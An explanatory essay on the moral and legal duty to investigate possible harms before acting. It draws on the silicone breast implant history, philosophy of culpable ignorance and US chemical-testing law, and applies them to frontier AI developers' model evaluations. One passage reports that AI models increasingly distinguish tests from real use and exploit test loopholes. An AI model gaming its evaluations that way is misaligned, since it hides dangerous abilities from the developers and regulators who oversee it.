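# The duty to investigate a possible harm before acting, and its application to AI developers

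## What a duty to investigate is

A duty to investigate is an obligation to seek information about a possible harm. It falls on someone who may be hurting other people, or may be about to, but does not know. Moral philosophers argue about when individuals have such a duty. Regulators impose versions of it on chemical and drug companies and on the builders of dams and roads, and courts apply a version to manufacturers. Lawmakers in California and the European Union have begun to write versions for companies that build artificial intelligence (AI).

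### Silicone breast implants

American surgeons were already using silicone breast implants when Congress tightened the law on medical devices in 1976, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept clearing them through a light notification procedure. According to the FDA's *Silicone Gel-Filled Breast Implant Timeline*, the agency waited until April 1991 to require full applications, with safety data, from the manufacturers. By then about a million American women had breast implants, and surgeons were fitting about 150,000 women a year with them. Many women reported symptoms they attributed to their implants, and the main worry was autoimmune and connective tissue disease.

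In November 1991 an advisory panel judged data from four manufacturers of silicone breast implants insufficient for approval. On 6 January 1992 the FDA's commissioner, David Kessler, asked surgeons to stop using the implants. FDA officials said in the agency's 1992 announcement that they had recently learned of relevant documents the agency might never have received. Kessler restricted sales that April. According to the Manhattan Institute, he explained that the manufacturers had failed to prove the implants safe, although nobody had found them dangerous.

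So after more than fifteen years of sales, nobody knew. A woman with aching joints had no way to find out, and her surgeon saw only his own patients. The manufacturers had the design records, the sales figures and the money.

It took years to learn whether silicone breast implants cause disease. In *Safety of Silicone Breast Implants*, an independent review requested by Congress, Bondurant, Ernster and Herdman (1999) noted that strong studies of large numbers of women had appeared only since the early 1990s, about when the FDA pressed for an answer. Their committee at the Institute of Medicine found that women with implants were no more likely than other women to develop cancer or several other major illnesses, as CancerNetwork reported in *IOM finds no link between silicone implants and cancer*. The main problems were local ones, such as pain, infection and disfigurement. The FDA approved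 two manufacturers' silicone implants in November 2006. In 2011 it identified a possible link between breast implants and a rare cancer of the immune system, anaplastic large cell lymphoma. The FDA's *Medical Device Reports of Breast Implant-Associated Anaplastic Large Cell Lymphoma* lists 1,380 reports of the disease and 64 reported deaths as of 30 June 2024.

### Investigating, and the duties next to it

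Several duties bore on the manufacturers at once, and it is easy to run them together.

| Duty | What it obliges a company to do | In the implant case |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Seek information it does not have | Run the studies that a full application needed |
| Disclose | Hand over information it has | Give the FDA the missing documents |
| Warn | Tell the people at risk | Tell women about rupture and repeat surgery |
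| Prevent | Change or stop the activity | Stop selling the implants |
| Compensate | Pay the people it has harmed | Pay women who proved injury in court |

A company can breach the duty to investigate without harming anyone. The 1992 suspicion about the implants turned out to be wrong, but the manufacturers had sold them for years without the studies that could have shown this. A company can also meet the duty and still cause harm, if it investigates thoroughly and finds nothing.

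The other duties depend heavily on this one, because a company that has not investigated a possible harm has nothing to disclose or warn about. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argued that American liability law made it rational for manufacturers not to investigate. Injured people had to produce research showing that the product caused their illness. Manufacturers were best able to do that research, but doing it risked giving evidence to the plaintiffs' lawyers. She wrote that over 80 per cent of chemicals in commerce had no available toxicity research. That figure is nearly thirty years old, but Wagner (2024), in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, still described corporations that delay legal responsibility by controlling the science.

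### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

How a company should investigate a possible harm depends on what it doesn't know. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of case histories of hazards from 1896 to 2000, distinguishes three conditions that people ordinarily call "uncertainty".

Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and can put probabilities on them. Lung disease from asbestos has been a risk in this sense since about 1965. Investigating such a risk means measuring and calculating, which conventional risk assessment does well.

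Under uncertainty, people know what might happen but have no sound basis for estimating how likely it is. The agency's example is antibiotics in animal feed, which might breed resistant infections in humans. A risk assessment in such a case would rely on invented probabilities. A study of the suspected harm would help, as would using safety margins and working through scenarios until the results are in.

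Ignorance means that no one has thought of the harm. Before 1974, no one had proposed that chlorofluorocarbons, valued for being inert, could damage the ozone layer. A study designed to look for a specific harm will not find one that no one has thought of. The European Environment Agency recommends long-term monitoring, drawing on a wide range of disciplines, and paying attention to properties that would make any unexpected harm worse, such as a chemical's persistence in the environment or irreversible effects.

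Implants went through all three. Rupture and hardening, to which the implants were prone according to California Healthline's *BREAST IMPLANTS*, were familiar complications, and researchers could turn them into rates by following patients. Autoimmune disease in 1992 was a named possibility with unknown odds. The lymphoma does not appear in the FDA's announcement of that year at all, and the details show how far off the question was. The FDA restricted silicone gel and left saline-filled implants on sale, since the suspicion concerned the gel. Yet 352 of the lymphoma reports involve saline implants. What stands out is the surface of the shell: 1,010 reports name a textured surface and 40 a smooth one. Where a report gave the interval, the median time from the last implant to diagnosis was eight years, so a short trial would have missed most cases even if someone had thought to look. (Doctors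 and companies under-report and sometimes report twice, so the FDA cautions against reading rates or causes out of these numbers alone.)

Bayesians reject this distinction because they hold that a subjective probability is always an adequate way to express what one does not know. *Towards inclusive social appraisal* contrasts this objection with other theorists' view that some situations offer no firm basis for any probability. The disagreement matters less here than it seems, because even a Bayesian in 1992 would have needed someone to raise the possibility of lymphoma before assigning it a probability.

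A decision-maker may also lack information that exists elsewhere, such as in a manufacturer's files. The European Environment Agency calls this institutional ignorance. Disclosure fixes it, whereas societal ignorance, where nobody has the information, requires research.

Wagner separates "preventable" uncertainty, which persists because nobody paid for the tests, from "trans-scientific" uncertainty, which no feasible experiment can remove. A duty to investigate can sensibly cover only the preventable kind. As an example of the trans-scientific kind, suppose a regulator wants 95 per cent confidence that a chemical gives cancer to fewer than one animal in a million. If the true rate were one in a million, the chance that *n* dosed animals would all stay free of cancer would be (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ, which drops to 5 per cent only when *n* reaches about three million. With as many untreated animals for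 comparison, the experiment would need about six million rodents, fed and housed for up to two years.

### "Find out first" and "do not act"

The precautionary principle holds that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone protection against serious harm. One of its leading formulations is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Versions of the precautionary principle differ a good deal in what they demand, and Luján and Todt (2011) point out in *Precaution* that there is no general agreement on how to interpret it. *The Idea of Precaution* examines a strict version, an obligation to prevent or limit possible damage even when its probability is known only to exceed zero. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* finds a looser premise behind most versions, that deliberation "or even action" can be justified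 before there is definitive evidence of harm.

Strict precaution restricts what a company does with its product, while a duty to investigate requires the company to learn more about the product, which it can often do while still selling it. In 1992 the FDA applied both to silicone gel breast implants, depending on why the patient wanted them. Women seeking augmentation, about 80 per cent of the market, could not have silicone gel. Women who needed reconstruction after surgery, or a replacement, could still get it by enrolling in a study.

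The demands to restrict a possible harm and to investigate it can obstruct each other. A ban leaves researchers fewer new patients to learn from. An open-ended inquiry gives a government a reason to wait, which the European Environment Agency calls "paralysis by analysis" and counts among the errors of the past century. For a while, British ministers neither restricted nor investigated BSE, or mad cow disease. Vets identified it in 1986, and the government kept reassuring the public that there was no evidence of various dangers. Cows did pass the disease to their calves, but the government's early position assumed they did not, and research into the question started only in 1989.

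The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists the objections that such principles cannot guide decisions, are redundant, or are irrational. These objections are weaker against a duty to investigate, which at least specifies an action, and the result determines what to do next. A test is also usually less burdensome than a ban, so a weaker suspicion can justify it. But an investigation does not protect anyone while it is under way.

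### Six questions for anyone drafting such a duty

"Find out first" is still not specific enough to follow. Wieland (2020), in *Ethics of ignorance*, observes that a duty to question all one's beliefs is poor advice, and that a duty to reflect "to some reasonable degree" is too vague to help anyone. To make the duty usable, we have to answer six questions about it, and the implant case shows what difference each answer makes.

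1. What triggers it? The trigger is the fact or degree of suspicion that brings the duty into force. For implants it was an administrative rule about a whole class of device, fifteen years after Congress had changed the law. Patients' complaints could have served as an earlier one.

2. How far does it go? The drafter needs a stopping rule, a condition under which the investigation counts as sufficient, and it ought to reflect the value of information, meaning how much a further result could improve the decision. If the FDA's advisers had such a rule, they did not agree on how to read it. They voted 9 to 6 in favour of the manufacturer Allergan's implants, with conditions, in 2003, and 5 to 4 against them in 2005 after the company had updated its application.

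3. What may the company do meanwhile? A regulator can impose an interim measure, a restriction that lasts while the investigation runs, or grant conditional release, which is permission to sell as long as specified research continues. The FDA used the first in 1992 and the second in 2006.

4. Who pays? The manufacturers had to supply the data for their own applications. Taxpayers funded the Institute of Medicine's review, and its budget roughly doubled once the committee saw the size of the job.

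5. Who investigates? The company knows the product best and has the most to lose from a bad result. Congress wanted an independent study partly because the existing research was so fragmented.

6. How can anyone tell whether the company did it? After approval, Mentor had to keep following the 1,008 women in its core study, and the FDA's *Mentor MemoryGel* page gives the follow-up rate at nine years as 59 per cent. Allergan's rate, on the FDA's *Allergan Natrelle* page, was 66 per cent of 715 women at ten years. Someone has to decide whether a study that has lost a third or more of its participants counts as done. The FDA also warned Allergan, according to RAPS's *FDA warns breast implant manufacturers*, for not adequately conducting a separate ten-year study.

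### Frontier developers and model evaluations

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. Lawmakers mostly set the threshold by computing power and revenue. California's SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It singles out "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Legislators first set that figure at $100 million and raised it to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Brookings's *What is California's AI safety law?* lists roughly five to eight companies above the threshold, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

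These companies know more about their products than anyone else does, as the implant manufacturers did, but they cannot work out a model's behaviour from its design. Engineers choose the structure of the model, the data and the goal of training. An automated process then adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs score well. Engineers don't write the resulting behaviour as rules, and nobody can yet reliably infer it from the weights. Success at one task is also a poor guide to performance on the next. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the abilities of leading systems "jagged", meaning that the same system can excel at hard problems and fail at easier ones.

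Developers therefore run model evaluations, which are empirical tests of what a trained model can do (its capability) or tends to do (its propensity). *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) defines an evaluation more narrowly, as a test that gives early warning before a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) shows why testers need to measure both capability and propensity. A model with excellent communication skills but little tendency to manipulate is less likely to succeed at persuading people than its skills alone would suggest.

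A model's propensities are harder to test than its abilities. Many evaluations describe a situation to the model and grade its answer, but *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) disputes that such answers show how the model would behave at work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes two other failures, in which testers leave out a relevant ability or check parts separately when the danger comes from combining them. Scoring a model on a known danger suits uncertainty about that danger, but ignorance of what the dangers are calls for open-ended testing, in which testers look for behaviour that nobody specified in advance.

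Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. The FDA did not have this difficulty with silicone. Even careful testing may be inconclusive. In 2025, after pre-release testing, several companies could not rule out that a new model would meaningfully help a novice develop biological weapons. They released the models with additional safeguards.

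## When not knowing is itself a moral failing

The English mathematician William Clifford, in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), described a shipowner about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship that had often needed repairs. He had heard doubts about whether it was seaworthy, and an overhaul would have been expensive. He told himself that the ship had survived many voyages and that Providence would look after the families on board, and by the time it sailed he sincerely believed it was safe. The ship sank in mid-ocean, and he collected the insurance.

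Clifford then supposed that the ship was sound after all and arrived safely. He held that the owner would be just as guilty, because he had no right to believe, on the evidence he had, that the ship was safe.

It is not obvious what the owner did wrong in that case, since nobody drowned. Clifford thought the wrong lay in the belief, and concluded that it is always wrong to believe something on insufficient evidence. One can reject that sweeping rule and still condemn the owner. He had a reason to doubt the ship, he could have paid for an inspection, and he left the emigrants to bear a risk he had chosen not to investigate. That is true whether or not the ship sinks. Clifford headed this part of his essay "The Duty of Inquiry", and people can choose whether to inquire even though they cannot simply decide what to believe.

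If the ship sinks, it is also unclear whether the owner is to blame for the drownings or only for not checking the ship, since by then he honestly believed it was safe.

### Culpable ignorance

In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith gave cases like this a structure that later writers still use. In one of her examples, a doctor treats a breathing problem with highly enriched oxygen and blinds the patient. He had not read the latest issue of his medical journal, which reported the danger and also that lower concentrations work equally well. Smith calls leaving the journal unread the "benighting act", an earlier act or omission that keeps a person ignorant. Giving the oxygen is the unwitting wrong that follows. Hormio explains in *Culpable Ignorance in a Collective Setting* that people can also benight themselves by making later discovery impossible, or by failing to put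 together things they already believe.

Those whom Smith calls Conservatives think the doctor's ignorance is no excuse, so he is to blame for the blindness as well as for not reading the journal. Moderates think his ignorance partly excuses him for the blindness. Liberals think it fully excuses him for the blindness, so he is to blame only for not reading the journal.

Suppose two doctors both leave the journal unread, and only one of them happens to get a patient who needs oxygen. Conservatives have to blame that doctor more than his colleague, although the two behaved identically. Smith concluded in 1983 that Conservatives and Moderates could defend themselves only by accepting moral luck, the idea that chance can affect how much blame a person deserves. She now thinks that neither moral luck nor any other argument fully supports them. If she is right, the person is to blame only for failing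 to find out, so it matters a great deal exactly what they were obliged to find out.

Smith also counts only later wrongs that fall within the known risks of the earlier lapse. Philosophers disagree about how specific the foreseen risk must be. Some require the person to have foreseen the very kind of harm that occurred, while others think it enough to have foreseen that someone might get hurt. A manufacturer that skipped its studies of breast implants and autoimmune disease, and so missed a lymphoma nobody had thought of, would escape blame for the lymphoma on the stricter view but perhaps not on the looser one.

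### Where the duty comes from

Most duties to find things out seem to serve other duties. A driver backing into a parking space should check that nobody is standing behind the car, because drivers have a duty not to run people over. Pongiglione (2021) gives this example in *Information, Ignorance, and Obligations to Know* and holds that obligations to know derive from our other moral obligations.

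Smith (2014) argued in *The Subjective Moral Duty to Inform Oneself before Acting* that the derivation is harder than it looks. Her argument was aimed at theories on which people's duties depend on what they believe rather than on the facts. These theories are attractive because people can follow them. A person can break a promise by accident, but it is much harder to accidentally do something they believe would break it.

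Swenson (2016), in *Subjective Deontology and the Duty to Gather Information*, sets out Smith's main case. Claire, a human resources manager, has to lay off one employee. The most just choice is to lay off whoever she believes is least productive. If she doesn't know who that is, the next best choice is to lay off Max, the most recent hire. She could find out, and she would act on what she learned, so clearly she ought to look. But if she doesn't look, her duty is to lay off Max, and she fulfills that duty by doing so.

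One might try to fix this by scoring the options. Suppose laying off the right person after looking is worth 12 points, and laying off Max without looking is worth 11. If Claire should do whatever earns the most points, she should look.

Smith objected that Claire has not earned the extra point. By looking, Claire gives herself a new and weightier duty, as making a promise would, and nobody has a general reason to take on weightier duties. Suppose Kate asks Devon to feed her cat and Fred asks him to feed his goldfish, and either could easily find someone else. Breaking a promise to feed the cat would be worse, but that gives Devon no reason to promise Kate rather than Fred. Smith inferred that breaking a promise has negative value but keeping one has no positive value of its own, and that the same is true of the duties Claire creates by looking or not looking. Both of Claire's options then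 score zero, so she no longer has a reason to look.

Swenson accepts this verdict on Devon but denies that Claire is like him. Laying off Max is regrettable because it only approximates what justice would ideally require, whereas feeding a goldfish is not regrettable. Acts that come closer to an ideal should therefore score higher, so Claire should investigate after all. This works for Claire, but Swenson adds that whenever someone has a duty to gather information, that duty is itself evidence that the scores should support gathering it. This protects the theory but does not help anyone who is unsure whether such a duty exists. Lee-Stronach (2020) argues in *The Problem of Ignorance* that decision theory gives a better measure of how much moral information matters.

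A law that only requires disclosure leaves companies in Claire's position, since those that never look have nothing to disclose.

### The regress of blame

It can be hard to justify blaming someone for neglecting a duty to find out, even when he plainly had that duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) reconstructs an argument that Michael Zimmerman published in 1997. Gideon Rosen later defended his own version of it.

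John works at a fitness centre. He presses a button, thinking it is a light switch, and starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on. She falls and breaks an arm. John did not know what he was doing, so he is to blame only if he is to blame for not knowing. He cannot choose his beliefs, so any blame for not knowing must come from something he did or failed to do earlier, such as throwing away the operating booklet unread. But he is to blame for that only if he knew at the time that it was wrong. If he did not know, his ignorance must be traced to a still earlier lapse, and the same condition applies to that lapse.

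The search can end only at something John did while consciously believing that, all things considered, he should not. Philosophers call this an akratic act. Zimmerman suspects that ignorant wrongdoing very rarely starts with one, and Rosen doubts that anyone can tell when it has. If they are right, people have little warrant for most of the blame they assign for ignorant wrongdoing. Even Clifford's shipowner might escape blame, because he thought that "perhaps" he ought to have the ship overhauled, which falls short of believing that it would be wrong not to.

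Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, extended the excuse to ignorance of right and wrong. In his example, a lord in ancient Sumer trades in slaves, in a society where nobody objects to slavery on principle. This is wrong, but Rosen thinks only a moral genius would have seen that, so he does not hold the lord responsible.

Many philosophers reply that the Sumerian lord is blameworthy because of how little he cares. On the view Wieland calls attributionism, people are culpable for their ignorance whenever it is due to a lack of moral concern. A slaveholder who beats a slave shows contempt for him, whatever the slaveholder believes about slavery. Blaming him does not require finding an earlier, knowing failure, so the regress never starts. Critics answer that people deserve blame only if they could reasonably have been expected to do better. Matthew Talbert, who defends attributionism,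 sees nothing unfair in blaming someone who has knowingly and deliberately harmed us, even if we could not have expected him to see that it was wrong.

This dispute is mostly about people who know the facts. The slaveholder knows that he is beating someone, but a manufacturer that has not tested its product may not know that it is hurting anyone. The philosopher Angela Smith extends the reply to ignorance of facts, arguing that forgetting a friend's birthday can also show how little one cares. Her argument fits Clifford's shipowner, who presumably would have inspected the ship if his own children had been sailing on it.

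Explaining blameworthy ignorance by a lack of concern does not fit people who care and still fail. In George Sher's example, Alessandra leaves the family dog in a hot car while she fetches her children from school, gets caught up in a dispute there, and forgets the dog for several hours. She bears the dog no ill will, yet she seems blameworthy. Sher and others conclude that it is enough for blame that she should and could have known. Talbert and Neil Levy suspect that people see the bad result and wrongly infer a lack of concern. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Murray and colleagues found evidence that people judging cases of forgetting look mainly at whether the person had an adequate opportunity to remember.

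The regress concerns blame, and a person can breach a duty without being to blame, so it does not undermine John's duty to read the booklet. A regulator can also tell companies in advance what they must investigate, so that they cannot plead ignorance of the duty. Even then, Zimmerman and Rosen would blame a company for ignoring the instruction only if it believed at the time that, all things considered, it should comply.

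### Acting while unsure

Guerrero (2007), in *Don’t Know, Don’t Kill*, rejects the first step of the argument, the claim that people who act from ignorance are to blame only if they are to blame for the ignorance. Suppose a woman has thought hard about whether some animal has moral status and cannot tell. Her uncertainty is not her fault, but Guerrero thinks she can still be culpable if she kills the animal, because she knew that killing it might be wrong. His principle forbids killing a being unless one can conclude, with enough confidence, that it has no moral status. *Culpable Ignorance and Causal Deviance* (2025) disputes the same step on different grounds, arguing that blame for a later wrong can derive from an earlier lapse without depending on blame for the ignorance.

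"Don't know, don't kill" tells people to refrain rather than to investigate, but *Must We Worry About Epistemic Shirkers?* (Bruno 2024) shows how the two are connected. In Berlin, some people throw lit fireworks into subway entrances on New Year's Eve. Not knowing that anyone is down there does not excuse them. They may throw only if they are sufficiently sure that the entrance is empty, usually because they have checked. Investigating is thus one way for a person in doubt to earn permission to act. Another is to wait, since, as Smith remarks, people often can and should defer a moral decision until they have better information. The shipowner's "perhaps" was enough to require him either to inspect the ship or to keep her in port.

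### Wilful ignorance and the shirker

Some people deliberately avoid finding out about a possible harm. When Gordon Liddy was preparing the Watergate break-in, the treasurer of Richard Nixon's re-election committee asked its finance chairman, Maurice Stans, why Liddy wanted $83,000. Stans said that he did not want to know, and that the treasurer did not want to know either.

Criminal courts commonly treat wilfully ignorant people as if they had known, on the theory that they are just as culpable. That theory is doubtful as a general rule. Suppose a courier suspects that a parcel contains drugs but leaves it sealed because his employer beats anyone who opens one. He has chosen not to know, but he seems less guilty than a courier who knows. A narrower rule would equate ignorance with knowledge only when the person had breached a duty of reasonable investigation. Under that rule, the courier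 would have a defence, but Stans would not, because he could simply have asked.

A cleverer evader tries not to learn that he has a duty at all. Bruno gives the example of Terry, who follows a pop singer online who takes up moral causes. Terry is comfortable with the way he lives, so he unsubscribes, hoping that nobody can blame him for his habits if he doesn't hear what is wrong with them. The next day the singer posts that a brand of trainers uses child labour. When Terry buys a pair a week later, he has no reasonable way of finding this out.

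Even if Terry had a duty not to make his other duties unknowable, he could dodge it by making sure that he never learned of it, and he could dodge any further duty in the same way. This is the shirker problem. Roy Sorensen concluded that people have some duties they cannot know about. Wieland proposed a duty that forbids people to make either their original duty or this new duty unknowable. Bruno objects that hardly anyone would think of such a duty unaided, so Terry could still plead that he had no way of knowing about it.

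Bruno's own solution is simpler. Terry unsubscribed because he suspected that he might learn something that would oblige him to change. He therefore knew that he was running a moral risk, and a person can be to blame for that without knowing which wrong he is risking. If a pill gave you two hours of pleasure and then made you break a promise, punch a stranger or shout a racist slur, with equal odds, it would be wrong to take it even though you could not know which of these you would do. Tammy, by contrast, skips the evening news to keep her mind clear before an exam. If she misses the same report about the trainers, she has done nothing wrong.

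Bruno also points out that shirking took Terry some effort and made him miss news of his favourite singer, so he could hardly complain that staying informed was too much trouble. A company can usually make that complaint, because studies cost money and it can remain ignorant by doing nothing.

*You Oughta Know* (Licon 2025) draws on experiments by Jason Dana and others on people who avoid learning whom their choices hurt. Participants who learn that a selfish choice will hurt other participants usually choose a fair outcome. But when the experiment lets them stay ignorant, some who would choose fairly if they knew prefer not to know. Onwezen and van der Weele describe a similar group among people who eat meat. Unlike indifferent consumers, this group cares about animals and avoids information about farming because it would trouble them.

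Licon argues that people who avoid knowledge in this way have a duty to acquire it if they can get it and are aware that having it would be enough to make them act rightly. Winston meets both conditions. He likes meat, and he throws away leaflets about animal farming and avoids a vegan acquaintance at mealtimes because he expects to be convinced.

The awareness condition oddly places the duty on people with a conscience and exempts those without one. No leaflet would change what an indifferent consumer does, so on this account he need not read any. A company could exempt itself by deciding in advance to keep selling its product whatever the tests showed. Licon treats culpable ignorance as a separate failing that depends on harm to others, and a duty to investigate must also be based on that harm.

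Licon and Bruno also disagree about suspicion. Licon thinks a credible suspicion can be enough to let someone avoid learning the facts but too weak to make her culpable, while Bruno thinks the suspicion is what makes her reckless. The fireworks example supports Bruno, since nobody would accept the excuse that the thrower only suspected there were people below.

### How much is too much to ask

A person who followed up every suspicion would have time for nothing else. Pongiglione writes that our obligations to know about the effects of our actions have increased dramatically. A shopper buys hundreds of things and couldn't look into them all, yet in any single case it seems fair to tell her that she should have looked up how a factory treats its workers. If we lowered the standard to what one person can manage, we would excuse her in the cases where she should have looked.

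Philosophers usually answer that the duty requires only reasonable effort. Rosen imagines Ed, who watches for signs as he walks through the woods but strays onto private land anyway. He could have checked the property records at the municipal office, but ordinary prudence does not require that of a walker. Cost also limits the duty. Bruno would not blame you for refusing to spend everything you own on a document showing that your best friend is depressed. These limits are sensible, but the shopper still has to guess how many factories to investigate.

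The objection is much weaker when the duty falls on an organisation. Hormio argues that organisations have fewer excuses for ignorance than individuals do, because they can fund research, assign experts to a question and hire the ones they lack. Rosen makes the related point that someone entrusted with a high-stakes decision because of his expertise may be at fault for not knowing even what was extremely hard to know. An organisation can fairly ignore matters outside its business, such as the environmental effects of hairdryers if it does not make any, but it decides what its business is. Boards may also disagree about whether a safety test is worth the money, and Hormio argues that a cost-benefit calculation cannot settle who is right, because it already contains moral assumptions.

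Organisations can also produce ignorance that no individual chose. In Hormio's main example, an electronics company switches to a cheaper manufacturer just before the peak season, and the rushed factory makes toasters with loose wires. Sharon, a sales representative, tells a retail chain in good faith that the toasters are sound, and one of them sets fire to a customer's house. Each department may have had some of the relevant information, but nobody combined it. Hormio concludes that the benighting act can belong to the company as a whole, without ill will from anyone.

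This is awkward for philosophers who base blame on a lack of concern, since everyone at the company may have cared about safety. Hormio allows that when a company's structure creates ignorance without anyone intending it, the company may not be to blame for the first harm. But once the company learns of the problem, it must fix how information travels between its departments, and it is negligent if it does not. Otherwise ignorance would protect the company in the way Terry wanted, even though no one there had chosen to be ignorant. An organisation's duty to investigate therefore includes asking what its own people already know.

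## How strong a suspicion must be before investigation is required

A law that requires companies to investigate must also specify when the duty starts. Under the main US chemicals law, the regulator traditionally needed some evidence of danger before it could make a company run a test. The European Union's chemicals law requires companies to supply data on every substance they sell in quantity, whether or not anyone suspects it of being harmful. EU nature conservation law comes closest to a precautionary approach, requiring an assessment of any project that might affect a protected site unless the authorities can rule out significant harm.

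### Testing on suspicion

Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) in 1976, partly to make manufacturers produce data on their own chemicals. Under section 4, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must require tests if it finds that a chemical "may present an unreasonable risk", that existing data are insufficient to determine its effects, and that testing is necessary to get the data. To restrict the chemical under section 6, EPA must find that it "presents or will present" such a risk.

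Testing a chemical should require less suspicion than banning it. Suppose a chemical would do $100 million of damage if it turned out to be harmful, a ban would cost $20 million, and a reliable test costs $300,000. Banning the chemical untested is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is above 20 per cent. Testing it first, and banning it only if the result is bad, has an expected cost of $300,000 plus *p* times $20 million, where *p* is the probability of harm. That is better than doing nothing once *p* passes about 0.4 per cent. Real tests miss some harms, and people can get hurt while they run, so this calculation makes testing look better than it is, but a cheap test can still be justified by a suspicion far too weak to justify a ban.

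Chief Judge Patricia Wald (1988), in *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. US Environmental Protection Agency*, considered how weak a suspicion can be and still justify mandatory testing. The case concerned 2-ethylhexanoic acid, a colourless liquid that factories use up in making metal soaps and other industrial products. No consumer product contained it, so EPA was worried only about skin contact among some 400 workers. One animal study had reported fetal malformations, though EPA conceded that the study was not state of the art. The acid also resembles valproic acid, which harms embryos. In 1986 EPA ordered three kinds of animal test, and the manufacturers' association sued, arguing that EPA had to show that an unreasonable risk was more likely than not.

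Much of the case concerned whether gloves kept the acid off workers' skin. A consultant hired by the association surveyed companies to show that their workers wore gloves, and Eastman Kodak found that no acid got through two kinds of glove soaked in it for seven hours. EPA replied that workers used five kinds of glove. It also pointed out that the consultant had visited no sites and asked no workers, and had told managers that their answers would go into comments on the proposed tests. Even so, a quarter of the respondents reported occasional skin contact, and 8 per cent did not tell employees to wear gloves.

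Wald upheld the tests. EPA needed only a "more-than-theoretical basis" for suspecting that some exposure occurred and that the acid was toxic enough at that level to present an unreasonable risk. EPA could infer exposure from how factories handled the acid, without documenting any instance of contact. The exposure did not have to be regular, since one dose might be enough to harm a fetus.

The manufacturers also objected that the animals in the worrying studies had received 10 to 30 times the dose a worker might get in a spill. Wald answered that if this disqualified the studies, EPA could do nothing until it paid for a low-dose study itself or someone happened to publish one. In other words, the agency would need the results of a test before it could demand the test. This seems to me the best argument for a low threshold, and it applies well beyond chemicals.

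A hunch is still not enough. The House committee that worked on the bill had ruled out findings based on "mere conjecture or speculation", and Wald held EPA to that standard. Another appeals court had said that same year that the agency must produce substantial evidence of "not fact, but doubt and uncertainty". Above that minimum, the stronger EPA's reasons to think a chemical was toxic, the less evidence of exposure it wanted before ordering a test. Anyone drafting a trigger for investigation could copy this approach, since it avoids treating a mild irritant and a suspected carcinogen alike.

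Wald upheld EPA's reading of the law only as reasonable, and the Supreme Court has since told judges to stop deferring to agencies in this way. But the low threshold will probably survive. In August 2026 the same appeals court interpreted similar words, "may present substantial danger", in the federal law on hazardous waste sites. According to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA Rule Designating PFOA and PFOS* (2026), the judges gave EPA no deference and still took "may" to mean a possibility, though they added that the danger must be "serious and real, not hypothesized".

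### Who has to justify the inquiry

The 1988 case was quick, taking four years from the first official recommendation to the last test result. *Chemical Regulation*, a 2013 report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that EPA could take three to five years to finalise a testing rule and that companies then needed another two to two and a half years to carry it out.

Congress responded in 2016 by letting EPA require tests with a simple order. The change also lets EPA order any test it needs to finish a formal risk evaluation of a chemical once that evaluation has begun, without first finding that the chemical "may present" a risk.

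EPA lost the first court ruling on this power, according to Bloomberg Law's *Industry Wins First Case Fighting EPA's Chemical Test Authority* (2024). In March 2022, EPA had ordered seven companies to test whether bobwhite quail could still reproduce when continuously fed 1,1,2-trichloroethane, a liquid used in chemical production. The companies' trade group, the Vinyl Institute, challenged the order, and the court vacated it in *Vinyl Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (Henderson, 2024).

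The court found several specific gaps in what EPA had published:

- EPA discussed only one existing bird study, a 1979 experiment on chicken eggs. It listed another, on a related chemical, without identifying it.
- It listed long-term data on mammals but did not explain why they could not stand in for data on birds.
- It stated that no method without live animals would work, but gave no reasons.
- It gave no evidence that it had considered the cost of the study, or whether laboratories were available to run it.

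EPA had answers to nearly all of this, though it had nothing on the availability of laboratories, even in its private files. One of its officials told the court that toxicologists don't extrapolate from mammals to birds, because the two differ too much in anatomy and physiology. Its lawyers explained that one computer model had found no similar chemicals, another covered only aquatic species, and a third was for predicting cancer in humans. EPA had also estimated the cost of the quail study, in a spreadsheet, at $288,283. But it had published none of this with the order, and the court refused to count reasons that the companies could see only after they sued.

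The Vinyl Institute argued that EPA had to show that birds encounter the chemical at levels that might be toxic before it could require the study. Two of the three judges rejected this argument because the Act makes manufacturers responsible for developing the data. The third did not join that part of the opinion. The "more-than-theoretical" test of 1988 did not apply either, because EPA was using its new power. EPA therefore needs less suspicion than before to require a study, but it must explain publicly why it needs the study and why no cheaper option or one kinder to animals would be enough. The company must then run the study or submit existing data that make it unnecessary. EPA has cancelled at least one required test after receiving such data.

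I think this division of work is sensible, because a regulator can easily write down what it has already read, while a company would usually have to do the research to contest a suspicion about its product.

### What the Act has produced

The Toxic Substances Control Act has led to very little testing, given its age. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1990) found that in the Act's first fourteen years EPA had obtained complete test data for six of the more than 60,000 chemicals in its inventory. By 2005 EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 chemicals, and it added 34 between 2009 and early 2013. EPA's *List of Chemicals Subject to Section 4 Test Orders* shows orders for 15 chemicals since the Act was reformed in 2016.

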